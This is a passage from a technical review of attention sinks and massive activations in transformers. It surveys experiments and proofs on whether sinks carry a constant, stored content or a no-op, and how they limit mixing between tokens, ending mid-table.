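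It is also uncertain whether massive activations grow because they weaken gradients. Training lowers the loss, and a smaller gradient at the first token does not in itself improve any prediction. The gradients that V-scale reduces also help train the early blocks that produce the massive activations. V-scale might therefore limit massive activations by weakening some of the gradients that make them grow, rather than by removing a need for them. Changing how strongly RMSNorm weakens gradients, while leaving the gradients from the value vectors alone, would help distinguish between these explanations.

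## What sink tokens carry in language models: a constant or stored content

If a massive activation has the same value in every text, it can't carry information about any particular text, but later layers can still rely on it as a constant. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this idea by overwriting the massive activations in two trained models. They overwrote the values once per forward pass, at the layer where they first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), and let the remaining layers run as usual.

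### Zeroing and averaging the massive activations

They either set the massive activations to zero or replaced each one with its average over 100 texts. The table gives perplexity on encyclopedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and average accuracy on five question-answering tasks.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
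| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to their average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to their average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tasks, so zeroing a few massive activations left both models with no useful ability on them. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their means, which removes only the differences between texts, had almost no effect. Those differences are small. In LLaMA2-13B, the two massive activations averaged −1,277.5 and −787.8, with standard deviations of about 1%, whereas ordinary activations often vary by more than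 their average size. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as fixed biases.

They also added up the value vectors of the sink tokens, each multiplied by its attention weight. In LLaMA2-7B, the sinks in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." are "Summer" and the first period, and their weighted sum was nearly identical for all the tokens that received it. Four other short prompts gave very similar sums within each of layers 3, 15 and 30. Because the sums include the attention weights, this result bears on both requirements for a constant bias: a fixed value vector and a stable weight.

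The weights probably vary more across a wider range of texts and sinks. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trains a classifier to detect false statements from the attention that sinks receive, which would not work if every sink always received the same attention. The classifier relies most on sinks with long value vectors, where a change in the attention weight has the largest effect on the head's output.

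Mean replacement also changes only two entries of each sink token's vector in LLaMA2-7B, and the other 4,094 could hold information about the text. Without RMSNorm's learned scaling factors, this would be unlikely in the earlier example, because normalization would shrink the ordinary entries, which together are only 0.4% as long as the two massive ones. But if the scaling factors were 100 times smaller for the two massive dimensions than for the rest, the ordinary entries would be about 43% as long as the massive ones. Peng and colleagues found that the scaling factors in LLaMA3.1-8B do shrink the largest entries to an ordinary size. Replacing the sink token's whole hidden state with its average would be a more complete test.

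Zeroing a massive activation is also hard to interpret because the activation shapes both the key and the value vector of its token. Without it, the token should stop attracting attention, and the heads would then mix in more information from ordinary tokens, as they did in the streaming experiment. The collapse could therefore come from the missing constant or from this extra mixing.

In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) removed most of the attention sink without changing the value vectors. They did this by setting the largest entry of each sink token's key to zero in two models that take video, audio and text. On two sets of questions about videos, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 65.79% to 61.31% and from 54.14% to 48.62%. The other model, video-SALMONN2+, lost about 6 and 14 points.

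Yoo and colleagues take these losses as a sign that sink keys carry meaningful information. A simpler explanation is that the zeroed entry normally draws queries to the sink. The losses show that the models need to place attention there, but they don't distinguish between harm from losing the sink's value vector and harm from attending more to everything else.

### Models that survive removal

LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B are closely related, so results from them are weak evidence about language models in general. In 2025, Owen and colleagues repeated the test on a wider range of models, this time with the BOS token in place. The table shows perplexity on WikiText for some of these models.

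| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | about 26 million |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

Zeroing massive activations also changed the perplexity of GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2 by no more than 0.15. It ruined Gemma-3-4B but hardly affected Gemma-3-12B. The claim that massive activations are indispensable therefore holds for some models but not others, even within a family.

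Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict how much removing massive activations would harm a model. Removal tended to do the most harm in models whose massive activations rise quickly in the first few layers, stay constant and fall quickly at the end, but the pattern was weak. In Falcon-2-11B, which removal barely harmed, the values instead grow in several steps through the middle layers. The researchers zeroed the values only where they first appeared, so later blocks that add to the same dimensions may have restored them in some models. Zeroing them after every layer would show whether Falcon-2-11B can work without them.

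Mean replacement barely changed perplexity in these models, but only the replacements on later tokens test whether sink tokens carry a constant. A BOS token has the same hidden state in every text, so replacing its massive activations with their average leaves them unchanged. The 2024 experiment is more informative about the first position because it left out the BOS token and the first word varied from text to text.

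### Weakening the sink

Even if a model needs a constant, the one it learns may be too large or too rigid. Shi and colleagues suspected this after finding that the first token's hidden state in Qwen3-4B points in nearly the same direction in every text. They describe it as a stable reference that all tokens share, but argue that its fixed direction makes attention less responsive to the input. The similarity is weak evidence that the whole vector is constant, because two massive entries can bring the cosine similarity close to 1 whatever the other entries are.

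Just before this token's vector enters the attention block, their method masks the entries with the largest RMSNorm scaling factors. They applied it to an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B without changing the model's weights. At a mask rate of 0.1, the average score on five tests rose from 64.43 to 64.91, with gains of 0.09 to 0.85 points on each test.

The sink became weaker but did not disappear. Shi and colleagues conclude that moderately reducing the sink's dominance works better than eliminating it. This agrees with the losses Yoo and colleagues saw when they removed most of the sink, although the two groups used different models and tasks. The gain of about half a point is small and doesn't show what the sink carries, because the mask changes the input to both the token's key and value vectors. The benefit could come from heads attending less to the sink or from the sink contributing something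 different when they do attend to it.

### What the first token can know

Because of the causal mask, the first token's hidden state depends only on its own identity. If that token is a fixed BOS marker, its entire hidden state is therefore constant across inputs, including the entries left unchanged by mean replacement. If the first token is an ordinary word, its hidden state could store which word it was, but nothing about the rest of the text.

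The first token is a convenient place for a constant, since every later token can attend to it. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models also put the constant in delimiters because these tokens carry little meaning that would be lost. They also suggest that massive activations appear only after a few layers because attention first has to copy the token's meaning elsewhere. These conjectures fit the finding that training LLaMA2 and Mistral to follow instructions left the values and positions of their massive activations largely unchanged.

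Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, put information about a text into the first token, which they call the BOS token in all their models, by changing the causal mask. While the model reads the prompt, the first token may attend to the entire prompt at one chosen layer. All other tokens keep the usual mask, and generation proceeds as normal. The first token's attention output at that layer changes from its own value vector to a weighted average of the value vectors across the whole prompt. Later layers compute the first token's keys and values from the altered hidden state.

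Zhu and colleagues tested whether the first token now identified its prompt, using 500 prompts that combined an image with a question. For each prompt, they averaged the hidden states of all the other tokens in the unmodified model, then checked whether the altered first token was more similar to its own prompt's average than to any of the other 499. At the best layer, this was true for 68% of prompts in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. Without the change to the mask, the first token's hidden state was nearly the same for every prompt.

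The intervention therefore created the stored content, so the result shows that a trained model can pass information through the first position, but not that it ordinarily does. In all four models tested, the method improved accuracy on two image-reasoning benchmarks by 0.74 to 2.58 points over the best competing method. Results on the other two image benchmarks were mixed.

The first token also became a weaker sink. Its share of attention fell by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. This would be expected if the heads' queries have learned to match a key with a fixed direction, since a hidden state that varies with the prompt disturbs that key. But Llama had the larger gain in average score over the next-best method (3.60 points, compared with 1.36 for Qwen), despite its smaller shift in attention. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't separate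 the effect of the stored information from that of the redirected attention.

Yoo and colleagues also lifted the mask for sink tokens, but the heads' outputs at those positions hardly changed, and accuracy rose by only 0.09 to 0.25 points. Their results may differ from those of Zhu and colleagues because the two groups lifted the mask at different layers. Yoo and colleagues lifted it starting at the layer where sinks first appear, and a vector with massive activations is hard to change. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark. If their layer came before the massive activations formed, the new content would have entered a vector that was still easy to change.

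### Later sinks and the "catch, tag, release" account

A sink further into the text can attend to everything before it, so the causal mask allows it to store information from that text. But many later sinks behave like the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period acquires its massive activations in the same layer as the first token, and their hidden states become almost identical. In Mixtral-8x7B, even with inputs of 4,096 tokens, most of the tokens with massive activations come early in the text, where there is little preceding text to store information from.

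*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* studies 11 model families and describes a different kind of sink. These secondary sinks mostly form in the middle layers, last for a varying number of layers and receive less attention than the first token, though still a significant amount. They are better candidates for storing content than the first token, because by the middle layers a token has had many chances to gather information from earlier words.

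In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose a use for later sinks that they call "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of the tokens that follow it. The head adds the sink's value vector to each of these tokens, tagging them with a common direction. The tagged tokens then continue through the residual stream, where later layers can select them by their tag.

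The researchers illustrate the idea with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. Each number x enters as the vector (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −s), where s is large. With s = 100, take the sequence 7, 1, separator, 2, 4, 6:

1. The logit of the 6 with the separator is 6 × 0 + (−1) × (−100) = 100. Its largest logit with any number is 6 × 7 + 1 = 43. The 2 and the 4 have smaller logits with the numbers, so all three numbers after the separator give it practically all their attention.
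2. The separator's value vector is (0, 100). Adding it raises the second entry of the 2, the 4 and the 6 from −1 to 99. For the 7, the 1 and the separator itself, the second entry becomes 0.
3. In the second layer, the 6 attends equally to all tokens with a large second entry and ignores the others. The output is the average of their first entries, (2 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 4.

The separator's value vector is (0, 100) in every sequence, so this sink stores no input-dependent content in that vector. The information is in which tokens receive the vector as a tag. Attention to the separator is near 1 for tokens after it and 0 for tokens before it, so a constant vector is enough to mark where a segment begins. Only these attention weights depart from the constant-bias reading. The preprint's abstract claims that averaging necessitates the mechanism, but the theorem only proves that a particular set of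 weights works, which doesn't rule out solutions without a sink.

The evidence from real models is less direct. In the third layer of Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head with two sinks. When they projected the head's outputs onto the two or three directions of greatest variation, the tokens clustered by which sink they attended to. This clustering is almost guaranteed, because tokens that give most of their attention to the same sink receive nearly the same vector. The tokens still formed similar clusters in layer 17, which suggests that the tag persists. However, tokens that attend to different sinks may also come from different parts of the prompt, which alone could keep the clusters separate.

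They also compared three ways of compressing the model by 50%. OATS keeps a simple component of each weight matrix that turned out to be necessary for the sinks in the head they examined. Wanda and SparseGPT don't specifically preserve this component, and the models compressed with them lost some sinks. All three compressed models did about equally well on exam questions without worked examples. As the number of examples in the prompt rose to five, the OATS model did better than the other two, while the SparseGPT model did not improve at all. Tags would be useful for keeping examples apart, but the three methods also change many weights that don't produce sinks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sinks.

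The conference version, *Attention Sinks*, also trains probes on the tags and finds that they carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. A constant tag could not carry this information by itself, so either the sink's value vector or the attention weight must differ between true and false statements. This is the clearest evidence that later sinks in text models carry content, although a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

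Zhang and colleagues see their account as compatible with the constant-bias and no-op readings. They hypothesize that those readings correctly describe the first token, and that their own applies to sinks whose position depends on the text. The causal mask supports the claim about the first token. The claim about the other sinks is too broad, because the first period in LLaMA2-7B is such a sink, and replacing its massive activations with constants doesn't hurt the model's performance.

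### Sinks among image tokens

Vision-language models usually encode an image with a vision transformer and insert the resulting tokens into a language model's input. Each patch can attend to the whole image inside the encoder, so even the first image token could carry information about all of it.

*See What You Are Told* (2025) found that many visual sinks are background patches with large values in the same dimensions as the language model's own sink. It identified them by checking whether an entry in one of these dimensions is at least 20 times the vector's root mean square. In models built on LLaMA-2-7B, the dimensions are 1415 and 2533.

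These sinks look more like constants than summaries of the image. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that their vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95 across images even before the first layer of the language model, although they start to act as sinks only after layer 2. At a similarity of 0.95, one vector still has a component perpendicular to the other that is about 31% of its length, and this component could hold some content.

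*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) distinguishes tokens that were already sinks inside the encoder from sinks that form in the language model. According to Yoo and colleagues' summary, it finds that encoder sinks carry coarse information about the image as a whole. But *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that the language model largely disregards these tokens. Both results can hold if the language model makes little use of the information they carry. *To Sink or Not to Sink* tries to increase that use by training separate projections into the language model for encoder sinks and for the other image tokens.

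Some disagreements come from how studies define a visual sink. When Yoo and colleagues applied the 20-times rule to Qwen2.5-Omni, most tokens in the deeper layers counted as sinks, including the tokens that showed a helicopter when the question was about the helicopter. In this model, the rule checks dimensions 458 and 2570, which are also outlier features, meaning they are large on many tokens. The stricter criterion for massive activations typically left one sink per layer. A study using the looser rule could therefore find content in "sinks" that are really ordinary image tokens.

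Yoo and colleagues call the sink's value vector a global signal, which can cause a similar confusion. By "global" they mean a bias that all tokens share, not a description of the whole scene. When they turned the head outputs of other tokens towards this vector, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points on three tests, and the tokens paid less attention to the sink. Their explanation is that the tokens have already received the bias, so they no longer need to attend to the sink for it.

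*Let ViT Speak* (2026) makes a stronger case for storage in a model where image tokens can attend to each other in both directions and only the text has a causal mask. It argues that training the model only to predict text encourages it to compress useful information into a few image tokens that all the text tokens can read. The design permits this, since even the first image token can attend to the whole image. But those few tokens could also receive heavy attention if their value vectors were constant. Replacing the vectors with their averages over many images would help distinguish stored content from a constant.

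## Attention sinks as a way for a head to do nothing

The simplest constant that a sink could add is zero. Attending to the sink would then be a no-op, as Clark and colleagues proposed for BERT's separator tokens. A head's softmax weights sum to one even when no token is relevant to it. If the head spread these weights over the text, it would add a mixture of irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. It can avoid this by giving nearly all its weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

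Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, put the argument in the form of an inequality. Suppose a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, its output has a length of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then

|v_sink| ≤ (δ + ε × V) / (1 − ε)

A head can attend strongly to one token and still add almost nothing only if that token's value vector is short. For example, if the sink gets 95% of the attention, the output has length at most 0.1 and the longest value vector has length 5, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.37. Researchers have found such short value vectors at sinks in BERT and LLaMA3-8B.

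The inequality doesn't show that a head needs a sink, because ordinary value vectors can also cancel out. The average of 100 unrelated vectors of equal length is only about a tenth as long as each of them. To see which solution training finds, Fesser and colleagues trained a single head to output zero for tokens on one side of a fixed plane and to reproduce all other tokens unchanged. In every run, the head learned a sink with a value vector near zero instead of spreading its attention. The task also shows why a model can't simply set a head's value weights to zero, since the head would then output zero for every token, including those it needs to process.

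### Why exact zeros push values to extremes

In 2023, *Quantizable Transformers* attributed the very large values in trained models to attention heads doing nothing. It examined BERT-base fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In layers 10 and 11, more than 97% of the outliers, defined as feed-forward outputs more than six standard deviations from the mean, were at [SEP], periods and commas.

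Dimension 180 had the most outliers in both layers. The researchers linked it to the third of the 12 heads, because each head works on 64 consecutive dimensions. This link is doubtful because only the heads' outputs are divided into blocks of 64, before the final matrix mixes them, and every head reads all 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The third head's behaviour is informative even if the link is wrong. It often gave almost all of its attention to [SEP], periods and commas. These tokens had small value vectors, so the head hardly changed the residual stream. On other inputs, it moved some attention to ordinary words and updated the residual stream for only part of the text.

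A vision transformer with 22 million parameters behaved similarly. Most outliers in layer 11 fell on uninformative patches, such as plain background, and a head in layer 12 gave most of its attention to the same patches. These patches' value vectors were clearly smaller than those of other patches but not as close to zero as in BERT, so the head came less close to doing nothing. The researchers suggest that the model may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to bring the vectors closer to zero.

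The researchers' explanation for the extreme values starts with softmax, which can't produce an exact zero from finite logits. Suppose a text has 127 tokens besides the sink, all with equal logits. For these tokens to share only 1% of the attention, the sink's logit must be about 9.4 higher than theirs. For 0.1%, the gap must be about 11.8, and every further tenfold reduction adds another 2.3. The attention block normalizes its input, which limits how far one token can stand out, so the researchers argue that the feed-forward block before it has to write a very large value to create such a gap. Because the unwanted weights never reach zero, a gradient always pushes the logits further apart and makes the outliers grow.

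Later experiments support the part about logits better than the part about outliers. Models retrained with other kinds of normalization showed that a head can get the gap it needs without a massive activation. The outliers also don't have to keep growing throughout training, because weight decay can stop their growth.

### A head that works on code and rests on prose

If a head uses its sink to do nothing, it should attend to the sink on some inputs and not on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) gives a clear example from Llama-2-7B, head 25 of layer 16 (counting from zero). The researchers call this head dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attends almost entirely to the first token, and active on GitHub code, where it spreads its attention over the text. Setting the head's output to zero raised the model's loss considerably on code but hardly changed it on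 Wikipedia.

Guo and colleagues reproduced the behaviour with an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy, in which each sequence is a BOS token followed by characters. Normally, the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), however, the next character repeats the character before the trigger, so a text that ends in "at" continues with "a". They trained a transformer with one layer and one head on this task. The head attended to the preceding character at the triggers and to the BOS token everywhere else. The BOS token also had the shortest value vector.

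With the attention head removed, the model could no longer copy, but it predicted ordinary characters as well as before. Removing the feed-forward block instead made its predictions of ordinary characters close to random, though it still copied much better than chance. On ordinary characters, the head's output can therefore only make predictions worse.

Guo and colleagues then analysed a simplified version of the model mathematically. Let α be the logit of the BOS token for an ordinary character, and let the M other tokens have logits of zero. The BOS token receives

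attention to BOS = exp(α) / (exp(α) + M)

If the BOS token's value vector is harmless, raising α improves predictions because it reduces what the head adds from the other tokens. The improvement shrinks as α rises, and α eventually grows at a rate proportional to exp(−2α). It therefore increases like half the natural logarithm of training time, so training ten times as long adds about 1.15 to α.

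If α is already large, nearly everything the head adds comes from the BOS token, and training removes the part of that token's value vector that distorts the predictions. Only a component that raises every character's score equally can remain, because the final softmax ignores it. With a vocabulary of 64 characters, this component of a randomly initialized vector is typically about 1/√64, or an eighth, of the vector's original length. As the value vector shrinks, attending to the BOS token distorts the predictions less, so the head can attend to it more, which leads training to shrink the vector further. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement.

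The theorem also allows solutions without a sink. The loss is equally low for a small α if the BOS token's value vector exactly cancels what the head adds from the other tokens. The trained models still developed a large α, probably because one fixed vector can't cancel a contribution that changes from text to text. The derivation assumes that each character occurs a fixed number of times, but in real sequences these counts vary.

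According to the analysis, the cycle should break if the attention weights no longer have to sum to one. Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The model learned both skills within about 200 steps, but the BOS token received no attention and its value vector did not shrink.

They looked for the same cycle in saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a much larger language model. In layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and the period tokens rose quickly to between 90% and 100% and stayed there. The value vectors of these tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the gap between the first token's logit and the others kept growing. These changes are consistent with mutual reinforcement, but they were measured on one short prompt about summer and winter and don't show that either change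 caused the other. In their 2026 survey, Su and colleagues still list the shrinking of sink value vectors as an unexplained part of the no-op theory.

### Removing the sink's value

The most direct test of whether a head is doing nothing is to set the sink's value vector to zero and leave its key unchanged. The head's attention weights stay the same, so any drop in performance must come from losing what the sink contributed. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports this test for the first token in two language models with standard attention. Zeroing the token's value vector in every head caused a negligible drop in performance. When it was zeroed only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention, the models performed about as well as before or slightly better.

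LLaMA2-7B collapsed when Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations. If a model can do without the first token's value vector, as the newer test suggests, the collapse is more likely to have come from heads mixing in too much ordinary text than from the loss of a constant. However, the two tests used different models, and the newer one would have left the value vector of a sink on a later period token intact.

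Removing a sink's key should do little harm if the heads can attend to another sink instead. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) edited the keys of sinks among the image tokens in vision-language models so that these tokens stopped attracting attention. In the four models with such sinks, accuracy changed by at most three points, and the probabilities for the first word of the answer barely changed. Most of the freed attention went to the sink in the text. In the paper's terms, the image sinks had "borrowed" it from there. Yoo and colleagues saw larger losses after editing sink keys, possibly because their edits also weakened the main sinks and left the heads with no good substitute.

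### Switching off whole heads

If a head does nothing on a given input, removing it should not change the model's answer. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each question in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they rescored every head and set the outputs of the apparently inactive ones to zero. They compared 12 ways of scoring heads, including the average attention on the first token and the average length of the head's output vectors.

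The table gives the largest share of heads that could be removed while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. The last column uses the best of the 11 scores that aren't just first-token attention.

| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
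| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The most reliable score for identifying inactive heads was the length of a head's output relative to the average in its layer. This makes sense if an inactive head is one that adds little, since a head can also produce a short output by attending to several tokens with small value vectors, and a head that attends heavily to the first token can still add something important.

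Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that a head's attention pattern can look dormant when its output is not, especially in OLMo-2. But some of the OLMo-2 heads they selected hardly qualify as sink heads. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, they had to lower the threshold for first-token attention to 0.077, far below the 0.3 that Gu and colleagues use. Removing a head that gives the first token only 8% of its attention doesn't test whether sink heads do nothing.

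Gu and colleagues found that 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B pass the 0.3 threshold on short texts, yet Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove at most 17% of heads in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Most heads with a sink must therefore contribute something. A head that gives the first token 30% of its attention still gives 70% to other tokens. Even a head that does nothing for nine tokens out of ten may be essential for the tenth, and removing it for a whole question also removes that contribution. Removing heads can thus identify those that are idle throughout an input, but it will miss those that are idle for only some of the tokens.

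The same distinction could explain another result from Yoo and colleagues. They removed heads one at a time and found that removing some heads improved performance and removing others harmed it, even when their sink scores were similarly high. They suggest that the sinks' value vectors carry functional information. But the heads whose removal harmed performance could equally have been active on a few important tokens.

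*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a sink token can matter to the model as a whole even when individual heads that attend to it are expendable. Removing the token takes the sink away from every head at once, including heads that perform a useful function elsewhere in the text.

### A task that forces a sink

The evidence above concerns what models happen to learn. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model must form a sink to solve one particular task. Each input is a BOS token followed by vectors with random content, one of which is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not the BOS token. At every other position, it must output zero.

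The theorem covers models with a single attention layer and a single head. For any small numbers ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every model whose worst error is below η gives the BOS token at least 1 − ε of its attention at every non-trigger position, on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. As the error approaches zero, attention to the BOS token therefore approaches 100% wherever the model has to do nothing.

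The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an accurate model often gave an ordinary token a noticeable weight γ at a position where the output must be zero. Ran-Milo cuts the sequence down to a few tokens to show that large contributions can't be cancelling each other out, so each token's contribution must be tiny. The ordinary token's value vector can then have a length of at most about η/γ. Because the content is random, this bound must hold for many tokens, including some pair z and z′ that differ clearly in only one entry.

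Ran-Milo then places z and z′ in separate three-token sequences, each between the BOS token and the trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between z and z′. But the value vectors of z and z′ are almost zero, and so is the BOS token's, because it has to output zero when it attends to itself. That leaves only the trigger's value vector, so the model's two outputs can differ only along that vector's direction. Since the content has at least two dimensions, Ran-Milo can choose z and z′ so that their difference doesn't lie along that direction. The model then gets at least one of the two outputs wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it is accurate.

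When the trigger is absent, the head can't put its attention on an ordinary token, because it needs that token's content when the trigger appears. The BOS token is the only one whose content it never needs. The proof doesn't depend on the exponential in softmax. It also works for any other attention mechanism whose weights sum to at least some fixed positive amount, provided that adding a token never increases the weight on another.

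ReLU attention doesn't meet the first condition, and Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU model that solves the task exactly without any attention to the BOS token. At the trigger, all the other tokens get the same positive score, and the model divides by their number to get the average. At every other position, all scores are zero, and so is the output. In experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, trained softmax models put nearly all their attention on the BOS token at non-trigger positions, while ReLU models put almost none there and were about as accurate.

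The result is much weaker for deeper models. It guarantees a strong sink in at least one layer and at one non-trigger position, but doesn't identify which layer or position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer gave the BOS token almost no attention, although other heads had clear sinks.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that a softmax model needs a sink to solve some tasks. Applying it to language models would also require showing that predicting text is one of those tasks. Ran-Milo points to the Llama-2 head that is inactive on prose and to a Gemma 7B head that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the BOS token. Their behavior resembles the artificial task, but nobody has shown that a language model needs such heads to predict text well.

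The task is also stricter than language modeling. It requires an output of almost exactly zero at every non-trigger position and is scored by the worst error, whereas language models are trained to minimize an average. The theoretical models also have no feed-forward blocks. In a real transformer, a later block could subtract a head's unwanted contribution if it was predictable, so the head's output would not always have to be near zero.

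The theorem also doesn't explain why sinks are so common. One sink at one position would satisfy it in a deep model, but over 90% of heads pass the usual threshold for a sink in several Llama models. Gu and colleagues' run with the lowest learning rate showed that a softmax model can predict comparatively well with few sinks. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues added gates that depend on the hidden state, sinks almost disappeared with little effect on perplexity. This is consistent with the theorem, because a gate gives a head another way to output zero.

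Some sinks aren't no-ops. In DINOv2 ViT-g, Fesser and colleagues found that sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. Sinks in the deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every patch, which the researchers call broadcasting.

They then changed the sinks' value vectors in trained vision transformers and measured the effect on the final patch vectors. For the first group, setting the value to zero made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value or blocking attention to the sinks disrupted the output. For the second group, removing the sink's contribution changed the output. Replacing its value with another sink's did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's, which suggests that these sinks add similar content and act more like a constant bias.

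## Attention sinks as a limit on mixing between tokens

A head that gives a sink 90% of its attention has only 10% left for all other tokens, whatever the sink's value vector contains. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they slow the mixing between tokens. A deep network that mixed its tokens freely in every layer would gradually lose the differences between them.

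### Over-mixing

Researchers know the problem well from graph neural networks, which update each node by combining information from its neighbours. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares it to mixing dollops of paint. The first brush strokes leave swirls of separate colours, but more strokes blend them into one.

In a transformer made only of attention layers, without residual connections, the differences between token vectors shrink exponentially with depth. This is called rank collapse, and Barbero and colleagues measure it as the distance of the token vectors from their mean. In a related failure, representational collapse, the last two token vectors of a text become almost identical as the text gets longer. Residual connections slow both by adding each layer's output to the token's existing vector.

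In a small example without an attention sink, two tokens, A and B, are represented by the numbers 6 and 2. Each gives 75% of its attention to itself and 25% to the other. The head outputs 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 for A and 3 for B, and adding these to the residual stream gives 11 and 5. The difference between the tokens grows from 4 to 6, but their sum doubles from 8 to 16, so the difference falls from 50% of the sum to 37.5%. This relative difference matters more because the next block normalizes its input. After ten such layers, the difference is about 3% of the sum.

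A sink with a value of zero that takes 90% of each token's attention shrinks the outputs to 0.5 and 0.3. The new numbers are then 6.5 and 2.3, and their difference is still 47.7% of their sum. After ten layers it is 31%. The sink also slows the spread of changes. If B's starting number changes slightly, then after ten layers A's number has changed 89% as much as B's without the sink, and 23% as much with it. In a real model, feed-forward blocks and learned weights can also push tokens apart, so the collapse need not be as fast as it is in this example without the sink.

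### A bound on sensitivity

Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by how much token j's vector at layer L changes when token i's input vector changes slightly. They prove that

sensitivity of j to i ≤ C^L × sum over paths from i to j of (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_L)

A path passes through one token per layer, starting at i and ending at j. The weight w of each step is the attention that the receiving token gives to the sending token, summed over all heads. If the two are the same token, the residual connection adds 1 to w. C limits how much any layer can amplify a change.

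In a model with 32 heads per layer, the weights of all steps into a token add up to 33, because each head's attention sums to 1 and the residual connection adds another 1. If every head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, the steps from all other positions add up to only 4.2. Changes to later tokens can't spread through the first token either, because it never attends to them. A sink in the middle of a text could pass on information from earlier tokens, so the first position works better for a sink that limits mixing.

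The bound is only an upper limit, and C^L can be very large in a deep model. The derivation also treats attention weights as fixed, although changing a word changes the queries and keys that determine them.

Barbero and colleagues expect stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. The bound grows with the number of layers and heads, but a longer text doesn't raise the total of 33 per layer, because it divides the same attention among more tokens. The prediction about length rests more on a separate result, which is that attention can't stay sharp as a text grows because the logits have a limited range.

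### Tests in Gemma and Llama

To see how far a change spreads, the researchers gave Gemma 7B a short biography of Shakespeare, changed "greatest" to "best", and compared the hidden states. Without the BOS token, the change affected the other tokens much more, and the attention patterns of four heads they examined became much smoother.

They then asked the model to add increasingly long lists of numbers. The final vectors lay further from their mean with the BOS token than without it, and the gap widened as the prompts grew. However, this distance also rises if the vectors' norms increase, so it doesn't measure only how distinct the vectors are.

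To study the effect of model size, they took three Llama 3.1 models and counted the heads that gave the BOS token more than 80% of their attention on average. They used the first 64 tokens of each of 170 texts.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
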